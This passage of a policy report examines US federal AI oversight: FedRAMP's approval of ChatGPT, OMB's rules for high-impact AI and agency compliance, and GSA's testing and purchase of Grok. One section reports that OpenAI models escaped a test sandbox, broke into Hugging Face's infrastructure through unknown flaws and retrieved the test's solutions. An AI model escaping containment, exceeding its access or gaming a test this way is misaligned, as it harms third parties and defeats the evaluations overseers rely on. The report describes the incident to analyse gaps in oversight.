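| GPT-5.6, inside the approved ChatGPT service | July 9, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 26 days |

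Counting from January 2024, when Chatterji and colleagues' adoption records begin, would take about four months off the first three gaps.

Most of the 32 months passed before FedRAMP started work on the product. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its priority list on September 2, 2025, two years after the commercial launch, according to its change log. The Moderate approval took about eight more months. It is unclear whether OpenAI looked for a sponsor during those two years, was put off by the expected wait, or had other priorities. If the older process discouraged OpenAI from applying, the approval requirement caused some of that earlier delay too.

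The new process also missed its early-November target for the Low level by about two months. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 probably caused much of the delay.

The delay to agencies was shorter than the gap, and the CIO Council's letter of August 12, 2025 helps estimate that delay. The council recommended ChatGPT, and more than five major agencies had shown demand for it. An agency that was ready to start on the day of the letter but waited for FedRAMP lost about five months if its data needed only the Low level and eight and a half months if it needed Moderate. HHS lost less, or nothing, if it kept to its planned authorization date of August 29. An agency that had been ready since 2023 lost much more, but there is little evidence of how many agencies were ready that early.

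Agencies get new models much faster once the service has been approved. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the Trump administration's request during a cybersecurity review (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI released it publicly on July 9 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*), and by August 4 agencies could use the models through the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). If GPT-5.6 had needed permission under the older rules for significant changes, a wait of 4 to 12 months would have delayed its arrival until sometime between November 2026 and July 2027.

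By November 2026, OpenAI offered agencies every flagship GPT model in its commercial API, but not its specialized models for images, speech and life science. In October, the FedRAMP version still lacked Work mode, and OpenAI was only gradually opening the desktop app to government customers. Both were listed as available a month later. FedRAMP therefore mainly delays a product's first entry. The delays are shorter for later features and very short for the main models.

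Agencies could also get ChatGPT through a cloud that the government had already approved. ChatGPT Gov is an interface that an agency installs and manages in its own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI announced it 15 months before OpenAI's own service reached the Moderate level. Each agency still had to install the software and get its own authorization, so use could have begun on the announcement date at the earliest. By late 2026, OpenAI also offered its coding tool, Codex, and its programming interface through Amazon's government cloud.

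### Whether established companies gained

Microsoft and Amazon benefited from the older process because they already had approved clouds. A developer without its own approval could sell to agencies through those clouds, and the agencies then became customers of the cloud company too. This advantage lasted longer because sponsors were scarce, and a new competitor that met the security requirements still needed a sponsor.

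The priority track favoured well-known chatbots. A small developer would have struggled to show demand from five major agencies, while OpenAI could encourage demand by cutting its price. In August 2025, before FedRAMP had approved the product, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares such deals with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are not really free. An agency that has trained its staff on one chatbot will be reluctant to switch. Approved developers can also add new models within weeks, while a competitor with a better model may still be working toward its first certification.

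But 20x has made entry easier for companies that the older process would probably have kept out. Perplexity obtained a full Class C certification while ChatGPT still had a pilot one. Perplexity also says its certified service has live web search, whereas the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT searches stored pages. If so, FedRAMP's rules don't prevent live search, and a newer supplier can compete by offering it.

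It is hard to tell whether the early approvals led to a lasting advantage. ChatGPT's Marketplace entry shows a single agency authorization, but FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on reuse in July 2026, so the true number may be much higher. FedRAMP says that agencies use the pilot-certified products widely but that it lacks the data to show this.

### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

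A chatbot could pass FedRAMP's security review and still give dangerous advice or, if it can act by itself, be prone to misusing its access.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They exploited previously unknown flaws and retrieved solutions to the test, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). One of the GPT-5.6 models was involved, and Kelley reports that OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 models available to agencies only weeks later.

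Under its own process, FedRAMP had little reason to intervene. The break-in started in a test environment, and certification covers the systems that could directly affect customers' information. OpenAI has said it uses change notifications to add features to the government service. If it added GPT-5.6 this way, it did not need FedRAMP's permission. An agency could still have barred its staff from using the model, but it would have had to decide that itself.

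In July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the break-in by saying that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not sell to federal agencies. Some companies had complained that they lacked the resources to fix them within days. FedRAMP's new framework expects suppliers to deal with serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days.

This is a sensible response to one part of the problem. If AI can find and exploit flaws quickly, suppliers have less time to repair them, and a purchasing condition gives them a commercial reason to hurry. It could also help private customers whose service shares systems with the government version. But faster repairs only protect a supplier from other people's models. They don't make its own model less likely to attack someone, and they can't remove flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which is the kind the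 OpenAI models used.

A chatbot's security was easier to separate from its behaviour when it only answered questions. By November 2026 the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT included automations and Codex, which can carry out programming tasks. An AI agent with access to an agency's files could cause a breach even if the supplier had protected its servers perfectly. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) interviewed former officials and security experts, who warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could open similar routes into government networks.

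OpenAI did not visibly lose federal business after the break-in. In September 2026 GSA expanded its agreement with the company to give federal, state, local and tribal governments a 50% discount on usage, including in the FedRAMP version. Officials may have examined the incident and been satisfied with OpenAI's explanation. But OpenAI did not need to change the model's behaviour to keep its certification, so FedRAMP put little direct pressure on the company to do so.

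### How reliable the security check is

Even on security, FedRAMP's approval guarantees less than it may appear to. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to reconstruct the review of GCC High, Microsoft's email and office software for sensitive government data.

The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. When GCC High reached FedRAMP for the final check, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how Microsoft encrypted data moving between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but never got the detail they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and Waterman restarted it after becoming director in 2024. The new team worked through only two of the package's many services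 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with a cover report that warned of unknown risks. According to an internal summary, refusal would have affected agencies already using the product. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams.

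Agencies can use a product while FedRAMP is still reviewing it, which shortens the delay but makes it harder for FedRAMP to reject the product. By the time reviewers reached a conclusion on GCC High, withdrawing it would have been expensive and disruptive. The same could happen with chatbots, since HHS planned to authorize ChatGPT months before FedRAMP had certified it.

ProPublica also found problems with the assessors. Suppliers choose and pay the firms that assess them, so an assessor that is too critical risks losing a client. FedRAMP encouraged the firms to share privately any concerns they were unwilling to put in their reports. A former reviewer said that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA says that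 the arrangement "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems formally.

FedRAMP avoided this conflict by assessing the priority chatbots itself, but that created another. It had promised quick approvals and was now also judging the evidence, and it is part of GSA, which had negotiated the discounts on the products. This does not show that the reviews were lax, but an outside assessor with no financial tie to the supplier would be more convincing.

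FedRAMP also authorizes services much faster than it used to, with a small staff. It completed 131 Rev5 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, compared with an average of under 50 a year over the five years to mid-2024, according to FedRAMP (2025). ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has about two dozen employees after staff cuts, and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Former staff called the program little more than a rubber stamp. The extra speed came partly from moving nearly all staff onto the backlog and partly from asking less of the final review, which now focuses on whether agencies have the information they need instead of trying to eliminate all risk.

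GSA defended this approach to ProPublica, saying that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide, and that the program has stronger oversight than in 2020. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write OMB's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, replied that the public expects more than paperwork from the program when something goes wrong.

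Some evidence suggests that FedRAMP has improved security. In GAO's 2019 review, almost half of the 24 agencies said the program had made their data safer, but this was their own opinion of the older process. A better test of 20x would compare the rate of serious security incidents at services approved under each process, adjusting for how sensitive their data are and how attractive the services are to attackers. With only eight full 20x certifications by early November 2026, it is too early to make that comparison.

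If FedRAMP only supplies information, the official who signs an agency's authorization carries more of the risk. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to review the evidence thoroughly. In 2026 GAO examined cloud systems at the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. The three agencies had not fully adopted key security practices, so GAO made 12 recommendations.

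## OMB's rules for high-impact AI in federal agencies

OMB requires federal agencies that rely on AI for consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, to test it, assess its effects on people and offer them a way to appeal, or else stop using it. These rules are separate from FedRAMP, which checks whether an AI supplier protects data but not whether an agency should use the AI for such decisions. The Biden administration wrote the rules in 2024, and the Trump administration kept most of them in 2025 but moved the compliance deadline to April 3, 2026.

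### From two risk categories to one

OMB issued the original memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It created two categories for AI that was a principal basis for decisions. AI was rights-impacting if the decisions concerned matters such as a person's civil liberties, housing, credit or government benefits, and safety-impacting if they concerned human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt a list of safeguards for both.

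Most uses missed that deadline. Agencies had reported 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses by mid-December, and OMB had given 206 of them extensions of up to a year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Many of the uses with extensions probably lacked only some of the safeguards. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* (2024) reports that by the same date agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

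The Trump administration's memorandum, M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, before the longest extensions had run out. It merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and gave agencies another 365 days. It kept the impact assessments, testing, independent review, monitoring, training, human oversight and appeals, as well as the duty to stop uses that don't comply. But agencies no longer have to:

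- notify people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them
- let people choose a human instead of the AI where practicable
- test whether the AI works less well for some demographic groups
- publish a plain-language notice about the system

The impact assessment must still cover civil rights, so an agency may test for discrimination anyway. But some of the safeguards have become harder for outsiders to check. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) shows that the 2025 version dropped several questions from the year before, including whether the AI could take significant actions without direct human involvement and how the agency notified people.

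### The seven required practices

For each high-impact use, OMB requires an agency to:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor won't reveal how its model works, the agency can send it queries and check the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
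3. Monitor the AI for declining performance, security problems and violations of people's rights.
4. Train the staff who act on its output.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage if something goes wrong.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

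The agency does all of this itself, and even the independent reviewer works there. OMB can ask for the records.

Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still follow the practices in a pilot where feasible, and let people opt in or out when possible.

The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices, but only with a written risk assessment showing that a practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Biden administration's memorandum, M-24-10, used the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the current standard as more permissive. The exemption for pilots is a clearer loosening, since M-24-10 had no equivalent.

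### What counts as a principal basis

The seven practices apply only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Both memoranda use this phrase, but it matters more in the newer one.

Each memorandum lists sensitive purposes, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants, for which OMB presumes that the safeguards apply. M-24-10 applied this presumption to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while M-25-21 applies it only to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. An agency is likely to dispute whether its AI serves as a principal basis.

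The presumption is also easier to overcome. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could overcome it, after a documented risk assessment. Now another official can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing, who can still overrule it.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that an AI summary or recommendation can still strongly influence who gets the job.

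OPM's reasoning is sound when officials actually review the applications. But an official with 300 applications and an AI score for each may look closely at only the top 20, in effect rejecting the other 280 on their scores alone. Under M-25-21, AI can be labeled high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score resumes and labelled the tool high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Under OPM's later, less strict advice, an agency with a similar tool might decide that it doesn't have to follow any of the seven practices.

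Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, suggests asking whether AI plays any part in a decision. Officials could answer that question more easily, but the rules would then cover many more uses. Some of these, where AI does little more than find a file, would need lighter safeguards.

Agencies apply the high-impact label very differently. High-impact uses make up 59% of the 2025 AI inventory at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 36% at Justice and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but only two of nearly 450 entries at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Different missions explain some of this variation, but less of it at HHS, because OMB's definition specifically includes effects on human health.

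### What agencies had done by April 2026

Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied, and it checked their inventories. The table summarizes the main results from its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did or reported | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing, by its own account |
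| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; kept one high-impact use | Monitoring unfinished, no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; kept two other high-impact uses | No information on appeals for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
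| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | No deployed high-impact uses left to document |
| GSA | Published its inventory late; said it had not had to end any use | No risk levels in the inventory |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses | Nothing to document |
| Justice, DHS, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply | Unknown |

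The VA has the most substantial record. Its high-impact uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The VA moved four uses out of deployment, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the entries contain little information about quality. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), seven of the nine risk fields are multiple choice, so the VA can report that it tested a tool without saying how often the tool was wrong.

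NASA told FedScoop that its remaining high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed two of those guardrails as incomplete. An agency's public statement is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than its inventory.

The five departments that posted no update may not have broken the rule. HHS had listed both of its high-impact uses as pre-deployment, and the risk fields are required only for deployed uses. However, one of the two entries also says that a contractor began using the tool in 2024, so the label may be wrong. The missing update matters more at Justice, which listed more than 300 uses, over a third of them high-impact.

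The April 3, 2026 deadline mattered most at DHS. ICE and Customs and Border Protection had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, since May 2025. In January 2026, ICE still had no finished impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process for the app. OMB's rule required ICE to stop using it if those were still missing at the deadline. DHS had been operating under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

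### From the deadline to late 2026

DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had filled in most of the risk information for its more than 50 high-impact uses, but did not explain what safeguards had been in place between April and July. It had also retired ICE's resume tool and the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to estimate whether immigrants would abscond. DHS gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the rule influenced either decision.

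DHS became stricter in one case. It reclassified the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE still fell short of the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

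An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, found that four of five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

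The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April. In September its inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An agency that reports no high-impact uses may therefore just not have looked carefully.

### Reclassification as a way out

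Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, had listed two Microsoft products as high-impact: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an AI assistant for office software, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants. In April 2026 the department changed both labels to "not high-impact". The laboratory could then keep using the products without completing the seven practices required for high-impact AI.

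The original labels may well have been wrong. Helping staff write emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision or action, and OMB's reporting guidance treats drafting and summarizing as routine uses that agencies may report collectively. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because a single label for the whole product can't distinguish an assistant that answers questions about parking from one that checks the safety of an experiment.

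The timing suggests that officials may have been trying to avoid work, but a deadline also gives them a reason to reread their lists and correct mistakes. The inventories show that the label changed and the duties no longer applied, but not why, and the department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

Other cases offer better evidence of motive. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" in July, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". This fits avoidance fairly well, since the move spared ICE from finishing the safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers after filling in the safeguard fields, so avoiding unfinished work is a less likely motive. But the agency erased the entries and gave no justification, even though M-25-21 generally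 requires a public one.

Sometimes the use may have changed. In 2024, HHS listed a tool that would sort reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which ones to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The lower label is reasonable if HHS dropped the recommendations, but if it only rewrote the description, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards.

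Reclassification is also much easier than a waiver. A waiver exempts a use from one or more named practices, but the chief AI officer must personally approve a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Reclassification exempts the use from all seven practices and requires a written notice only if the use is on OMB's list of sensitive purposes. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it described, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was for a document search tool that the Energy Department had already labelled not high-impact.

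Agencies had determined that 110 AI uses presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. High-impact uses made up 12% of about 3,600 entries, or roughly 430, so the 110 were about one in five of the two groups combined. At DHS, the share was nearly half in January, with 46 uses determined not to be high-impact and 51 labelled high-impact.

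Across the government, agencies labelled a smaller share of uses high-impact than the 16% they had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, but this is weak evidence of evasion. The number of uses with these labels rose from roughly 340 to 430, and the share fell partly because NASA added about 400 entries, mostly related to research.

OMB's rules make a named official accountable for each high-impact use by requiring that person to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk. If the agency reclassifies the use as not high-impact, the rules no longer require that signature, and people affected by the AI have only the appeal rights that other laws give them.

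### Slow approvals or weak enforcement

OPM makes the best-documented case that the rules slow useful tools. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. If so, some agencies probably did extra paperwork or avoided tools that would have helped them. OPM also reminded agencies that the label does not prohibit a use, which suggests that some had treated it as a ban.

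However, none of this shows how long any tool was delayed, because the inventories record when a use began but not when staff first wanted it. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has complained that agencies often get outdated technology because approvals take too long, but he was talking about purchasing and security reviews.

In some of the riskiest cases, the rules did not delay the use of AI. ICE deployed Mobile Fortify and its resume tool before finishing the required practices. It also used a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year while the public inventory still listed the tool as pre-deployment.

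The evidence of weak enforcement is stronger. In 2024 OMB extended the deadline for about nine in ten covered uses. In 2026 DHS published its update months late, and the IRS was still promising impact assessments in September. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticized agencies' plans for complying with M-24-10.

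These studies and audits mostly measure documentation rather than harm. Tools may work well without a test report, as IRS managers believe theirs do, or work poorly with all nine fields filled in. Finding out whether the practices make AI safer would require data on error rates or successful appeals from before and after agencies adopted them, and the inventories don't collect that data.

Some agencies may also lack the staff to do the work. An IT official at the Agriculture Department expresses this view in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Langevin expects small agencies to struggle most because they must design their own procedures with few specialists.

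Slow approvals and weak enforcement can coexist because each agency classifies its own AI uses. A cautious agency labels a hiring tool high-impact and meets the extra requirements, while a less cautious one decides that the tool only supports a human and skips them. The rules then add the most work at the agencies that need them least. OMB could reduce both problems by checking a sample of classifications each year and publishing the reasons for its decisions. That would reassure agencies about harmless tools and make it riskier to mislabel dangerous ones.

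There is little sign that the rules have changed vendors' products. The rules bind agencies, not vendors, and OMB covers contract terms in separate purchasing memoranda, M-25-22 and M-26-04. FedScoop's accounts of the deadline and DHS's revisions describe new labels, new deployment stages and retired tools, but no redesigned product. Some changes may have gone unnoticed, because the inventory records a vendor's name but not what the vendor altered. Still, vendors have little reason to change a product while an agency can solve its problem by relabeling it. The Energy Department, for example, could keep using Copilot without Microsoft altering it.

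## GSA: model tests, the Grok purchase and the 2026 contract clause

OMB's rules bind agencies, but GSA deals with AI vendors directly. It chooses which models to offer agencies and writes contract terms that vendors must accept to sell through it. Either role could give developers a reason to change their products. In 2025, GSA's purchase of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, tested how it chooses models. GSA's standard contract clause for AI became mandatory on October 19, 2026.

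### How GSA offers models to agencies

In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog that is its main sales channel. GSA says federal, state and local buyers spent over $52.5 billion through the schedule in fiscal year 2025.

GSA also negotiates discounts directly with technology companies under OneGov, a strategy it launched in April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency per year, and Google later charged 47 cents. The deals may have sped up other approvals too. A former GSA employee and a second unnamed person told FedScoop in August 2025 that officials now had a new reason to speed up security reviews.

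The nominal prices are now ending. OpenAI switched to charging by usage in September 2026 under its OneGov agreement (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies that came to depend on a $1 chatbot must now budget for unpredictable bills, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. For some agencies, cost may soon limit AI use more than approval does.

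The third channel is USAi, a platform GSA launched in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several companies before buying any. An agency that uses USAi doesn't have to purchase and authorize each model separately. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reports that 15 agencies were using it by April 2026 and others were on a waiting list. USAi was free at first, but FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reports that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage.

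Unlike FedRAMP, GSA tests how models behave. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained the process in August 2025. A safety team runs sets of test questions on a "family" of related models, tries to provoke bad answers, and takes the results to a safety board. GSA approves the families that pass. Whitman did not say what score a model needs.

### How Grok left the schedule and came back

The earliest document in the Grok case is an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to government. The file included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25" and referred to the Multiple Award Schedule, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, so GSA had probably accepted xAI's terms by June 26, 2025.

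In early July, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler comments on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently told it to "not shy away" from certain claims by adding an instruction to its system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before any user's question. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologized, blaming a "code path update". It also promised tighter safeguards, Fortune (2025) reports. Days after the apology, xAI launched a range of products called Grok for Government and announced that every federal agency could buy them through GSA, according to FedScoop.

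In August, GSA announced its listings of the three rival chatbots and opened USAi without Grok. Carahsoft's website no longer showed xAI's federal offering. Unnamed sources told Wired that GSA had dropped a planned discount deal with xAI, and two of them believed Grok's hateful posts were the reason. GSA did not confirm this. It said it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence was not a final decision.

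Wired then obtained an internal email, which Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, told staff in late August that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House). This is stronger evidence than the unnamed sources. It shows that Gruenbaum thought Grok had been taken off the schedule and that he attributed the demand for its return to the White House, but it does not show why Grok was removed.

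On September 25, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, until March 2027 for $0.42 per agency, regardless of the number of users. xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies install the models.

A GSA official told FedScoop that tests supported the decision (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). The safety team had tried to reproduce the reported problems with Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systematic bias and looked for the cause. GSA's chief data office then concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

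The tests' influence on the decision is hard to judge. In August, Whitman was still waiting for the evaluation of Grok 3 and 4 before going to the safety board. The tests therefore ended between then and September 25, possibly after Gruenbaum's email. If his staff already knew that the White House wanted Grok approved, a pass is less convincing.

Even a careful test might have missed the July problem. If the cause was an instruction that xAI had since removed, the models could have legitimately passed in September. A one-time test also gives little evidence of what a developer will change later, and xAI could have added a similar instruction in October.

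GSA's caution delayed xAI only briefly. The company's discount deal came about seven weeks after GSA announced the listings of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In August, more than 30 advocacy groups had asked OMB to keep Grok out of government, arguing that its biased answers violated the administration's own principles. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, wrote again in October, arguing that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted those principles.

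### The warnings of early 2026

In January 2026, X users used Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and of children. Researchers estimated it had made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, according to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. He announced that xAI would restrict image generation and editing to paying customers, and the company said it had added safeguards.

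J.B. Branch of Public Citizen replied that Grok's own website and app could still produce sexualized images in independent tests. Branch's main legal argument, in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, is that OMB's guidance lets agencies suspend an AI system when new evidence reveals risks they can't adequately reduce. Branch thinks agencies were obliged to suspend Grok until they had reviewed it, but GSA kept it on the schedule.

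In February, a federal website directed the public to the consumer version of Grok, which agencies were not buying. An official defended this to Government Executive (2026) partly by calling Grok "an approved government tool". But GSA had approved the model for agencies to use under its safety team's guidelines, which do not apply to people using the public chatbot.

On February 27, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported warnings from inside GSA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA). Most of the account comes from people the newspaper did not name:

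- A GSA team had circulated a report on Grok's safety problems to senior officials. The Journal quotes its finding of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".
- Safety concerns were the main reason Grok was not on USAi. Officials were told to display xAI's logo there anyway.
- A classified NSA review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models, including Claude, did not have.
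- The Pentagon's head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, had sent warnings up the chain of command. He left in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

The people who spoke to the Journal also said officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

Gruenbaum said on the record that GSA had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on the schedule. Musk and xAI did not respond. Johnson did not confirm or deny the account, but pointed the newspaper to a post in which he praised his team for delivering in "impossible situations".

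GSA's approval does not necessarily contradict its team's warning. An "unguarded configuration" is presumably the model without extra filters around it, so the chief data office may have approved Grok only for use with filters. But the reported fault resembles one that Musk acknowledged after the posts in July 2025, when, as Branch recounts, he said Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts". If GSA's team found the same tendency months later, xAI had not fully corrected it in the model itself.

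The Pentagon went further than GSA and agreed in February 2026 to use Grok in classified systems, according to an Axios report that Warren's office cites. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses, which Anthropic had refused. Warren asked what tests the department had run on Grok and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems GSA and the NSA had found. A Pentagon spokesman had already told the Journal that the department was excited to have xAI on board.

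### Where Grok stands now

*War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, on August 31, 2026. The service is approved for sensitive but unclassified information. Its suggested uses include managing supplies and doing market research for procurement staff. Civilian agencies can still buy Grok through GSA for $0.42 until March 2027.

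It is less clear whether Grok ever joined USAi. In February, the Journal found xAI's logo on the site but no xAI model. In April, Nextgov/FCW listed xAI among USAi's model providers, although it could have relied on the logos. In November, USAi's website listed only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as sources of models that agencies could connect to their own software, so Grok was probably still unavailable, at least for that purpose.

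xAI did change its product during this period. It removed the July instruction, restricted image tools and built a government version. The first two changes followed public scandals, and there is no sign that GSA demanded either. The government version is a response to government buyers, but its known approval concerns the protection of data and not what Grok will agree to do. GSA's gate delayed Grok by a few weeks at most and had no documented effect on its behaviour.

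In March 2026, GSA reached an agreement on evaluating models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI. CAISI's expertise could make GSA's tests more rigorous. But in the Grok case, GSA staff reportedly found problems, and more senior officials kept the model on sale. Better tests will change such decisions only if a bad result has consequences. The first draft of GSA's contract clause, published the same month, reserved the government's right to run its own tests but set no score below which GSA would stop selling a model.

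### From the memoranda to a contract clause

The clause grew out of three White House documents. In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, which set general rules for buying AI, including a preference for American products and a requirement that agencies stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow "unbiased AI principles", which require truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which explained how agencies should apply the order in their contracts.

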